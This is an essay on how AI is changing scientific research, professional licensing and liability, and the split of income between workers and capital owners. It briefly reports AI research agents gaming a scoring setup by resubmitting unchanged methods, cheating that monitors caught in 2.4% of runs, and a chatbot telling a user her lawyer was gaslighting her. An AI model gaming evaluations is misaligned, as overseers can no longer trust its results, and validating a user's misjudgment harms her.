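If an expert takes 10 days to check each result and 80% of the results are right, she spends 12.5 days on average for each correct one. If only 10% are right, she spends 100 days, and might be better off doing the research herself.

If each of the 372 groups in OpenAI's release has one main result, about 216 of these results have no formal proof. One expert spending 10 working days on each would need almost ten years to check them. Producing them took the equivalent of 27 days of ChatGPT Pro, not counting failed attempts.

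Lean reduces V a great deal, but someone still has to confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. An earlier and more famous result was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for that solution doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but one different from the one in the paper. A formal proof also can't show that a result is new or interesting.

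Other sciences have nothing like Lean, and their peer review was unreliable before AI. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI could make peer review worse by giving reviewers more papers to read, or improve it by catching mistakes that tired reviewers miss. In Kirgis and colleagues' own study, AI reviewers correctly rejected both papers, but they weren't tested on a good one, so they may reject everything.

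Humans and AI may miss some of the same errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen in AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear standard of success, and that it could leave people confident in an unsafe system. More checking helps little if every checker misses the same errors. Even in Chen and colleagues' tightly controlled setting, monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, not counting any it missed. For instance, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

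The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In a later company study, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. For now, the need for human review protects the jobs of people who can tell good research from bad. But it also changes their work, and in some teams reading everything Claude produces could take more than half the working week.

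### Who gets the credit

Scientists receive jobs, grants and prizes largely for being the first to discover something, and AI makes it harder to tell who was first. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, published in September 2026, led to a dispute about this. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data, using their ideas and then spending about $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denies this. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how some mathematicians had accused the company of research misconduct over ten other results a month earlier. If such suspicions spread, scientists will have a reason to keep unfinished ideas away from AI systems and perhaps from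 each other.

Researchers also get little credit for checking AI's results. In late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. Two of the researchers who proposed it in 1999 are among the three now studying the disproof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they are unpaid and have stressed that their participation doesn't certify the result. In an open letter described by Inc. Russia, they ask how their field should recognise people who verify and explain AI's discoveries. A career system that rewards only the first proof would give these people nothing for work that other researchers depend on.

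Scientists still have authority that AI companies want. OpenAI's mathematical advisers recommended against letting a company choose which experts see a result first, partly because the company gains credibility from those experts' reputations. That authority depends on experts understanding the result. A professor at Monash University wrote that a senior colleague had found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If a computer can confirm a proof that no expert can follow, people have less reason to ask an expert whether it is correct, though they may still want one to explain what it means.

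### Who decides what to study

A government or foundation that wants a question answered has to find scientists willing to work on it. The scientists can refuse, propose something else or spend part of the money on their own ideas, which gives them some control over the research agenda. A company that can have AI do the research doesn't have to negotiate with scientists, and can assign thousands of agents to a question overnight.

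Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, came to exceed its monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. This use costs Anthropic less than list price, but a university would have to pay the full amount.

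Computing budgets may matter most for the hardest problems, and early access to models for the rest. Almost no mathematics department could afford the alleged $15 million for Navier–Stokes. If the average result in OpenAI's October release really took three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a department could afford hundreds like it, but it doesn't have the model, which OpenAI has not released.

AI companies are starting to act as funders. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. This helps researchers who could not pay, but makes their work depend on a company that can end the offer. OpenAI also decides when outsiders see its own results. It has withheld a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics while five physicists study it.

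Some mathematicians want to resist. The Association for Human Mathematics called OpenAI's October release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. A boycott would put pressure on OpenAI only while the company needs mathematicians to check and vouch for its results. It would also have to be widespread, and many mathematicians are enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard, one of the five physicists studying the withheld proof, called the release the start of a new era.

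### Scientists' careers

Scientists who use AI have done well so far. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. This is a correlation, and ambitious scientists in well-funded groups were probably more likely to adopt AI. Most of the papers that used AI relied on older machine-learning tools, which analyse data but can't carry out a project.

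The effects on science as a whole are less good. Hao and colleagues found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and with scientists engaging 22% less with each other's work. AI is most useful where there is plenty of data, so researchers move towards those questions. This may be a sensible career choice for each researcher, but questions with little data get less attention. AI agents could continue this narrowing. In Chen and colleagues' study, the variety of the agents' ideas declined slightly as their scores rose, and there is no obvious reason why a system optimized for high scores would work on questions that nobody can score.

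In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a widely cited paper that had seemed to provide better evidence on how AI affects different scientists. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported on 1,018 scientists at a company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials. It claimed that the scientists discovered 44% more materials, that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work.

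This removed what had looked like the strongest evidence that AI speeds up discovery in a physical laboratory and that it helps top scientists most. Both claims could still be true. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people gain from AI agents that know less than they do. But anyone who was convinced of either claim by the MIT paper now has reason to be unsure again.

Jobs are probably most at risk for people starting their careers, although US employment of life scientists grew faster than average in 2023–25. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of new technical staff in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The company was growing fast and restructuring then, so AI may not be the only cause. An AI company is also not a typical employer of scientists.

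A doctoral student usually learns by solving a problem that is open but not too hard, and her supervisor gets publishable results in return. AI can now solve many such problems in hours, at least in mathematics. Supervisors could still set them as exercises, but the solutions would no longer be publishable, so a student would need another way to show her ability. Funders would also have to pay for her training without getting new results from it. The researchers checking the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ask in their letter how their field should support students through this change.

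## How professions use licensing and liability to keep work human

The law protects medicine, legal practice and several other professions against outsiders, and much of that protection applies to AI too. OpenAI could publish its mathematics without any mathematician's permission because nobody needs a licence to prove a theorem, but it could not open a surgery or represent someone in court without one.

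Sociologists use the term "occupational closure" for keeping outsiders from doing an occupation's work through licences, credentials or law. The idea goes back to Max Weber, who described in *Economy and Society* (1922) how people competing for the same income band together and exclude others because of a visible characteristic, such as origin or religion. Educational certificates can serve the same purpose.

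In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott added that professions compete with each other for control over kinds of work, or "jurisdiction". They claim it in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and who controls the work often differs between the three. A nurse, for example, may routinely do work officially reserved for doctors. AI can take on professional work in the same way, without any change in the law, as when a lawyer lets it draft her contracts.

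### Licences

In the US, state legislatures decide which work requires a licence, and boards made up mostly of members of the profession usually decide who gets one. Doctors therefore have a lot of influence over the rules for doctors, but a state can overrule them, as Utah has done.

A 2024 Utah law lets state agencies agree not to enforce certain rules against companies testing AI services (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the trial covers 190 drugs, excludes painkillers and ADHD drugs, and costs patients $4 per renewal. Doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI can work alone.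 State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

The American Medical Association, the main US doctors' association, warned that AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks. Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it about the state's trial of AI prescribing and that the trial endangered residents. The state kept the trial but removed two drugs from it, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

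The first results are good but not decisive. Over five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore have renewed about 65 that the doctor would not have. Two doctors might also disagree on some of these. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

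Illinois, by contrast, enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* in August 2025, which reserves therapy for qualified professionals. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and a therapist must approve any treatment plan it writes. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's licensing department (IDFPR), lists protecting patients and protecting therapists' jobs as aims.

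The Illinois law has a large gap. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), so people can probably still discuss their anxiety with a general chatbot. There seem to be no reported fines under the law so far.

Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists Illinois among the seven. Two of the others, Colorado and Tennessee, have weaker laws that forbid companies to present AI as a therapist but don't ban the chatbots themselves, according to Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a ban in September 2026 because he thought it was too broad, and invited a narrower bill.

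A company that can't get permission in one state can try another. Doctronic has talked to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and has considered seeking national approval. A state can fine a company that does business there, but it has little power over a website run from abroad and almost none over an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

### Unauthorised practice

A licence is worth little if anyone can do the work without one, so states also have laws against unauthorised practice. Legislatures write most of these laws, though for the legal profession the state's highest court often helps decide what counts as practice.

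People may still represent themselves in court, so the easiest way around these laws is to use AI to prepare one's own case. A woman who has ChatGPT write her court filings counts legally as representing herself. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without a lawyer. This figure is rough because software that detects AI text makes mistakes.

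The case Kalish describes could decide whether the AI company is breaking the law when this happens. According to the insurer Nippon Life, a woman named Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. When her lawyer told her she couldn't, she asked ChatGPT whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it answered that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to file 21 motions, a subpoena and later a second lawsuit, as ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports. Nippon wants OpenAI to pay for the trouble this caused.

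OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending in October. Even if OpenAI wins, other plaintiffs could sue under a different Illinois law, which has banned corporations from providing legal services since 1917 and seems to fit an AI company better. Nippon sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

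The history of these laws supports both the generous view that they protect clients and the cynical view that they protect lawyers from competition. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed, and said the restriction protected clients from unskilled representatives. Yet in 1842 New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law, and in 1851 Indiana gave every voter the same right. Later in the century, as Kalish recounts, companies began to do legal work without lawyers, which gave lawyers much stronger competition.

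Medicine has similar cases. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, which lets users create chatbot characters. The state alleges that a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number (Mondaq, *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*). The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. In October, parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should reduce her medication (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

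### A signature on every document

The third barrier is a rule that AI may do the work only if a licensed person approves it. Legislatures, licensing boards, courts and clients can all impose such a rule. It can protect licence-holders while removing the jobs of the people who work for them.

Suppose a town requires a licensed engineer's signature on every building plan. The town has ten licensed engineers and 100 juniors, all working 40 hours a week. Each plan takes ten hours of junior work at $50 an hour and one hour of checking by a licensed engineer. Clients pay $700 per plan, which leaves the licensed engineer $200. Then an AI becomes able to draft the plans for $20 each.

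| | Before AI | AI drafts, one-hour check | AI drafts, six-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans per week | 400 | 400 | about 1,670 |
| Price per plan | $700 | $700 | $40 |
| Juniors employed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensed engineers needed | 10 | 10 | about 4 |
| Licensed engineer's pay per hour | $200 | $680 | $200 |

If the check still takes an hour, the ten engineers can't sign more than 400 plans a week. Clients were willing to pay $700 each for that many, so the rule can keep the fee at $700 even though 100 of the 110 jobs are gone. The juniors who held those jobs lose $200,000 a week in pay, of which $192,000 goes to the licensed engineers and $8,000 to the AI supplier. A supplier without rivals would charge more.

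The last column shows what happens if engineers need only six minutes per plan and compete on price. It assumes that they could earn $200 an hour elsewhere and that the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. Plans become much cheaper and clients order about four times as many, but the town needs only four of its ten engineers. Licence-holders therefore benefit from a signature rule only if complying takes much of their time, or if they avoid competing with each other.

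People in the same profession have reasons to want different rules. Licensed engineers would want a slow, careful check, which may also be the safest option. Juniors would want limits on what AI may draft. The loss of junior jobs could later help engineers who already have a licence, because many licences require years of supervised practice and fewer people would qualify to compete with them.

Utah's newest trial reduces physician review of AI-written prescriptions in stages. In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering these prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews afterwards. After that, a physician has to check only 10% each month. With one prescription per patient, that comes to about 1,450 of the first 10,000. Every prescription still carries a clinician's name,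 even though no person writes it. The profession does have some say this time. Nolla met the licensing board before the trial started, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Colorado has had a stricter rule for therapy since August. AI may communicate therapeutically with a client only if the therapist takes part in real time, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*. One therapist can't take part in hundreds of conversations at once, so the number of therapists has to grow with the number of clients. This protects far more jobs than requiring a professional's signature does, but it also gives up most of the possible savings.

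Professional rules can limit fees as well as protect them. The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' association, lets lawyers use AI but holds them responsible for checking its output. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) adds that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spend, and that charging the same fixed fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. If state regulators enforce this, law firms will find it harder than the engineers to keep all the savings from AI.

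California has applied the idea of human sign-off to management. A law Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system's output, starting in July 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that when an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must confirm the decision using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records. This means a manager can't simply click "approve" on a long list of names. The law is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring and promotion.

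Unions sponsored the California law and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of the cost, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law doesn't stop a company from replacing its staff with AI, as long as a person confirms who loses their job. A companion law only requires employers to disclose automation in the notices they must already give before mass layoffs. California went further in health care. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

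### Liability and insurance

Liability can keep people involved even where no rule requires it. If a hospital has to pay for an AI's mistakes, it may decide that having a doctor review the AI's output is worth the cost. Courts and legislatures set the rules on who pays, but insurers also have influence, because a hospital can hardly use a system that its insurer refuses to cover.

An AI company can get past the liability barrier by buying insurance for the AI itself, as Doctronic has done. Its malpractice policy holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Whether a company can afford such a policy depends on how often the AI does serious harm. Suppose a bad prescription renewal leads to a claim of $500,000. If this happens once in 250,000 renewals, it adds $2 to the cost of each, which a $4 fee could cover. If it happens once in 50,000, it adds $10, and the service loses money unless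 it raises its fee. Liability therefore protects a profession only until AI is safe enough to insure cheaply, but a licence requirement can last longer.

AI companies can also argue that professional duties don't apply to them. In November 2026 OpenAI told a court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If courts accept both this argument and OpenAI's defence in the Nippon case, ChatGPT would be free to answer the questions people ask lawyers and therapists without a licence or the duties that come with it. OpenAI could still be liable in other ways, for example as the maker of a faulty product.

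Some lawmakers want to close this gap. A bill that passed the New York Senate in May would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. It was still pending in the Assembly in mid-2026.

### Protection and price

The strongest argument for these barriers is that clients often can't tell good advice from bad until it is too late. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient renewing a prescription may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. Bad advice can also harm people other than the client. Nippon and the court had to deal with filings Dela Torre had prepared with ChatGPT, although neither had chosen to use it.

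A licence also makes it clear who is responsible, since a board can take it away. But this only works if the licence-holder had a real chance to prevent a mistake. A physician who checks a tenth of the prescriptions a month after they are issued can't stop a harmful one. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they hardly control.

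But licensing also makes services more expensive, and studies often don't find that it improves quality. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, reviewed the research and found that stricter licensing came with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. The closest parallel to AI may be nurse practitioners, who in some US states can prescribe only under a doctor's supervision. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Morris Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter rules for nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16%, but found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

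Licensing has sometimes saved lives, though. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied US midwives in the early twentieth century and found that licensing them reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had little training, so a minimum standard could make a large difference. None of these studies compares licensed people with AI, and whether keeping AI out would also save lives probably depends on whether its mistakes are more like those of an untrained midwife or an experienced nurse.

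The effect of a ban also depends on what people would do without AI. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Most of them couldn't turn to a lawyer instead of a chatbot, so a ban would protect them from bad advice but also leave them without any advice. Dela Torre's case is different because she had a lawyer, whose advice was apparently right.

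The savings can look larger than they are. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. But the app's custom-mixed medicines add about $50 a month, and the price of a visit doesn't include medicine either. The app may still be the better choice for someone who lives far from a dermatologist or can't get an appointment.

The legal profession can survive with less protection, as it does in England and Wales. Anyone there may give legal advice, and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation. In 2025 the solicitors' regulator also approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help clients recover small debts. Its human solicitors remain accountable for the work.

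### Professions without a licence

Translators and programmers have almost none of these protections. Some countries require a sworn translator for official documents, but a company can translate its website into Spanish by machine and publish the result without approval from a licensing board or court. Writing software doesn't require a licence either, and a company can use AI to write its code without a programmer's signature.

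Employment records show that the number of employed translators has fallen while the number of lawyers has grown. Licensing may be part of the reason, but the two jobs also differ in how easily their work can be codified. The number of software developers grew too, although they need no licence, so demand for a profession's work can protect it even when the law doesn't. A licensed profession can still shed many of its workers. Paralegals and junior staff often do work that the law allows anyone to do under a lawyer's supervision, so a law firm can give this work to AI without anyone's permission.

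## How income could move from professional pay to the owners of AI

A law can require a lawyer's signature on a document, but it doesn't determine who gets the money her firm no longer pays to juniors. In the law-firm example, that money went to the AI supplier when it had no rivals, and to the client when suppliers and firms competed. Economists similarly study how a whole country's income is divided between workers and the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres.

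### The owners' share of income

The standard model combines capital K and labour L to produce output Y:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + (1-a)L^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right]^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

Here a is the weight of capital in production, and s is now the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily capital can take the place of labour. In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which works out at $a(Y/K)^{1/s}$. Multiplying this by K and dividing by Y gives the owners' share of income:

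$$\text{owners' share} = \frac{aK^{\frac{s-1}{s}}}{aK^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + (1-a)L^{\frac{s-1}{s}}}$$

Suppose a is 0.4 and the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker, then accumulates ten. The result depends on s:

| | Before | s = 0.5 | s = 2 | s unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.48 | 4.60 |
| Workers receive | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| Owners receive | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.36 | 4.00 |
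| Owners' share | 40% | 6% | 68% | 87% |

If s is below 1, extra machines are of little use without extra people to run them, so workers become the scarce input and collect most of the income. If s is above 1, machines stay useful as they multiply, and the owners' share of income rises. If s is exactly 1, the owners' share stays at 40%.

More capital of the same kind never lowers wages in this model. With s = 2, workers' pay nearly doubles, even though their share of income drops from 60% to 32%. Pay can fall only if the technology changes so that machines do people's work for less. If an AI can do an hour of legal work for $20, a lawyer can't charge much more than that for the same work.

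### Why AI could make capital a substitute for workers

In the past, s seems to have been below 1. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. For example, a worker can use only so many hammers, so as owners accumulate more of them, each hammer earns less and wages rise. This may be why the owners' share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

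If AI software can do an accountant's whole job, building another data centre is like training more accountants, except that the data centre needs no extra workers and its owner collects the pay. AI that could do most jobs would therefore push s above 1. No data can confirm this yet, because every past estimate of s comes from an economy in which people did nearly all the thinking.

Professionals could also lose income while the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, stays the same. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income, including $25 in professional pay. If AI cuts professional pay to $15, and the $10 that customers save goes to wages for builders, nurses and cooks, workers as a whole still receive $60.

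### If AI could do all work

The most dramatic forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Korinek and Suh simulate its arrival in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their business-as-usual scenario, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages and owners' income grow at almost the same rate. In the main AGI scenario, machines take over every remaining task within 20 years. Output eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. Wages rise slightly at first, but collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

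Wages can collapse even while some tasks still need people, because displaced workers crowd into those tasks until there are more workers than the tasks require. The surplus workers must compete with machines, which lowers everyone's pay to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Tasks that only people can do therefore protect pay only if few people can do them. Licences and long training slow this movement of workers, so pay could hold up longer in medicine than in translation. In another of the scenarios, automation slows after wages fall, and wages start growing again as capital accumulates.

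Trammell and Patel look at what happens after AGI arrives, without predicting when it will. They expect the share of income going to owners of capital to approach 100% once capital no longer needs labour, so the distribution of income would depend on who owns capital. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They think the coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

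Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related argument by Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can rise by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate and people keep the rank they started with.

Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen instead, because rich people save more and can make investments that small savers can't. Even a small difference in returns is enough to widen them. A family with 100 times as much wealth as another will still have 100 times as much after 50 years if both reinvest everything at 10% a year, but about 246 times as much if the richer family earns 12%.

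These arguments assume that courts and governments would keep enforcing today's property rights. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI could dominate everything while property law stayed stable. He also points to farming, where machines displaced most workers and people found other valuable things to do. This example is weaker evidence about AGI than about ordinary automation, because AGI by definition could do the new cognitive work too.

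### Whether human work would stay scarce

People may still want some things from other people. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that this "relational sector" would stay scarce. Concerts and sport are the usual examples, and some people might also want a human therapist.

Even a mild preference of this kind can have a large effect. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives an example in which a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L is

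$$u(K,L) = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Even if machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one, human work can end up with almost all spending. This happens if the amount of human work stays at one unit per person while machine-made goods multiply. People soon have almost all the machine-made goods they want, so the price of another one collapses. Human work's share of spending rises from 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person to 52% at five units and 99% at ten.

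Trammell nevertheless thinks that the labour share will approach zero in the long run. His main objection is that people (and later AI) keep inventing new goods, so machines don't just make more of the same ones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, even though nobody else can make it, because other companies kept launching new drinks. Human company also takes time, so someone who spends an evening at a human concert gives up something that a machine may do better. Lawsuits could absorb a lot of money too. If both sides can hire unlimited AI lawyers, each may keep hiring more to keep up with the other, and the fees would go to the owners of the AI.

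These objections concern the very long run. It matters more for professionals that clients would value most of their work just as much if a machine did it equally well. A patient may prefer to hear a diagnosis from a doctor, but few people would pay extra for a tax return because a human filled it in. The arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US GDP, so there is little work valued for its human touch that displaced accountants could move into. Such work could also pay very unequally, with most of the money going to a few stars.

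### Obsolete equipment and taxes

Owners have to spend some of their income replacing equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. If they receive $68 of every $100 of output and spend $30 on replacements, they keep $38 of the remaining $70, so their share is 68% of gross income but 54% of net income. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, lists this distinction among several questions he found hard to keep apart in the debate. Trammell and Patel expect equipment to become obsolete faster as technology speeds up, so the difference between gross and net income could grow. Professionals wouldn't gain from this, though, if machines also made the replacements.

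Governments could also tax the owners more. They would need to, just to keep their revenue from falling, because they generally tax income from capital at lower rates than pay. If a country taxes salaries at 35% and profits at 20%, it loses $15 billion a year for every $100 billion a year that moves from salaries to profits.

Trammell and Patel argue that a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Without coordination, investors can avoid a country's tax by building their next data centre somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she puts all new investment into the other country and capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might in an automated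 economy, this takes a year at most. Countries could tax land instead, since nobody can move it, but all natural resources together provide only about 5% of world income.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing autonomous AGI systems to harvesting. A government that takes too much now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people prefer income today to income later. They apply this to proposals such as taxes on computing power, public wealth funds and windfall clauses, in which a company promises to share any extraordinary profits.

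### Whether one company could dominate the market

So far, "owners" has meant everyone who owns capital. How much of this income goes to the companies that build AI models depends on how much competition they face, and economists and lawyers disagree about that.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes several forces that favour a few large companies. Training a model is very expensive but running it is cheap, so a company with many customers has a lower training cost per customer than a small rival. Spending on computing for the leading models has roughly tripled every year, and unless the market grows as fast, it can support fewer and fewer developers. A company with the best model can also use it to build the next one faster and pull further ahead. METR's finding that Anthropic's research has sped up makes this last mechanism more plausible than it was in 2024,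 although Anthropic's rivals use AI in their research too.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) answers that rivals can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They also doubt that a large user base gives a company much advantage. Developers now improve their models mainly by training them on hard problems with checkable answers, which requires good engineers more than user data.

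Both sides could be right about different parts of the market. Suppose the best model today costs $1 billion to train. On the trends they cite, 16 months later a rival could match it for $250 million, but the best model would cost about $4.5 billion. The top of the market would become harder to enter, while matching last year's best model would become cheaper. How much the leaders can charge would then depend on how many customers need the best model and how far behind the free, open-weight models are.

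The record so far favours Goldstein and Salib. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the other paper, predicted that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. By November 2024, 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce. They warn, however, that online platforms also competed fiercely and lost a lot of money for years, until a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. While investors subsidise low prices, those prices are weak evidence that competition will last.

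Investors have put large sums into AI developers. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round of $110 billion, and Anthropic announced one of $30 billion that valued the company at $380 billion. That valuation reflects investors' expectations rather than past earnings. Goldstein and Salib cite a press report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) had passed $25 billion by early March 2026, compared with an expected figure of just over $13 billion for the whole of 2025. Both figures are unaudited, and revenue has grown a lot since. As of early 2026 the leading developers were still making significant losses, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to spending on research and growth.

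### Developers, suppliers, users and customers

Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which AI developers become enormous but make little profit. By 2045 the world economy produces $672 trillion a year, and four AI companies have automated about 6% of it. Each company takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1%, or $100 billion, as profit because competition is so strong. They suggest AI could even reduce wealth inequality in such a world, because most of the gains would go to people who own no part of these companies.

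At a profit margin of 1%, though, most of the other $9.9 trillion of a developer's revenue would pay for computing power and energy, so it would go to the owners of chip companies, data centres and power stations rather than to customers. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains. Even if the four developers kept 30% of their revenue, their combined profit of $12 trillion would be less than 2% of world income, so the question of whether they will be monopolies concerns only a small share of the money.

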